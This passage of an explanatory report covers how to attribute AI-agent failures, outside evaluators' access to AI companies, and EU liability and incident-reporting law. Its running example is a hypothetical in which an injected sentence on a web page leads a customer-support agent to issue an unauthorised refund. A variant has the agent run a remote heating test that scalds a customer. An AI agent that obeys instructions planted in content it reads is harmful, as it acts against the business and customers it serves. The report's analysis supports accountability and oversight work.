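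Access has since improved at one company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reported. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the text. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. Those limits may be reasonable for a general assessment, but customer data includes three of the five layers: the deployer's prompt, its documents and its users' messages. Even an investigator with this access could not reconstruct an incident at a customer's site unless the customer agreed to share that data.

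OpenAI's terms seem more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, including METR, and said in a footnote that METR's work there would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI also chooses which staff another assessor, Apollo Research, can interview, and may withhold information from it to protect intellectual property. If it does, it will most likely withhold details of its training methods, which an investigator would examine to learn why the weights behave as they do.

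It also matters who pays for an evaluation. Anthropic directly funds the evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

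### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on such a system or substantially modifies it. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and technical access. A provider must also have written agreements with its suppliers of models, tools and other components, except for some free and open-source components, covering the information and access it needs to meet its duties. These rules give the provider, but not the person harmed, a way to get records from other companies in the chain.

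Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and to investigate. The provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This may be the Act's most useful rule for attributing failures, because every rerun depends on the original configuration. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days Anthropic kept requests by default in 2025.

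These duties have not taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, an ordinary customer-support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The draft code of practice that Ezell and colleagues quote called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. The final code, which companies can choose to sign, also requires a root cause analysis but not reruns, so a company could satisfy it with an explanation based on reading transcripts.

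The new Product Liability Directive (2024) deals with compensation and treats software as a product. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. But only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so the shop couldn't use it to recover $400.

Suppose instead that an injected instruction had led the agent to run a remote heating test on the customer's internet-connected machine, and water from the cracked tank had scalded her. Once she made a plausible case against the software's manufacturer, the court could order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it held, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company failed to comply, the court would have to presume the product was defective.

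Disclosure may not be enough, because the claimant would still have to understand what she received. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut the presumption, and a well-documented set of reruns would be a good way to try. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company already has, so a court probably could not use it to make the company run a new ablation.

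The measured shares would not reduce her compensation. The stranger's page accounts for 46% of the failure by Shapley value, but under the Directive a third party's contribution doesn't lower what the manufacturer of a defective product owes. If several companies are liable, she can claim the whole amount from any of them. The shares could affect how the companies later divide that amount among themselves under national law.

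National rules on proof still apply to negligence claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with a presumption of causation for such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What a finding should contain

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose two ways to support a claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers can restore a saved state and continue the run with that item removed, replaced or attributed to another source, or they can use an estimation method validated against such experiments and report its error rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say readers should treat any other such claim as unverified by intervention. Few studies would meet this standard. When two language models coded 41 papers on agent failures for them, one model found a single paper that restored a mid-run state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

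Their proposal covers an agent's history, but it extends naturally to all five layers. For the refund, a defensible finding would include the following:

| Item | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure, fixed in advance | A refund that the shop's policy does not allow |
| Configuration | Model identifier and settings, prompt, index, scaffolding version and customer's message, with every part that the investigators had to guess |
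| Replay certificate | Failure rate of the restored system beside that of real complaints from the same day |
| Reference versions, with reasons | The previous week's prompt, the page without the injected sentence, approval above $100 as in the contract |
| Runs and intervals | 200 runs for each combination |
| Interactions tested | All eight combinations of the three layers |
| Layers left untested | Weights and user input |
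| Changes to the plan | Any test added or dropped after the first results |
| Access | Who ran the tests, what they could not see, and who could edit the report |

The certificate must itself be tested to show that it would have detected a bad restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately changed single fields in their snapshots 45 times, and their check detected every change. It could not detect changes in anything the snapshots did not save, such as the position of the random number stream.

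METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful models for the last row. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that METR had the right to disclose whether any conclusion depended significantly on redacted material. Such a disclosure is more useful than a count of redactions, because one redacted failure rate can matter more than ten redacted names.

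The central paragraph of the shop's report might then read:

> In the restored configuration, the agent issued an unauthorised refund in 160 of 200 runs (80%, 95% interval 73.9% to 85.0%). The rate fell to 4% (2.0% to 7.7%) when the investigators removed the injected sentence, to 20% (15.0% to 26.1%) when they added the approval step, and to 30% (24.1% to 36.7%) when they restored the previous week's prompt. Of the 80 percentage points, 38 (margin of error 11) arose only when the injected sentence, the missing approval step and the newer prompt were combined. The investigators did not vary the weights or the customer's message and make no finding about either. The contract required approval for refunds above $100, and the software firm had not built the approval step.

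This lists three causes without choosing a main one and states the breach in a separate sentence from the measurements. A reader who wants a probable cause can pick one but will have to justify the choice.

Null results need the same care, because a company will cite them to clear its own layer. Suppose the model's developer substitutes an earlier checkpoint and again gets 160 refunds in 200 runs. The two checkpoints' true refund rates could still differ by about 8 percentage points in either direction. With 20 runs per checkpoint and the same 80% rate, they could differ by about 25 points, and the developer could still accurately report that it had found no difference.
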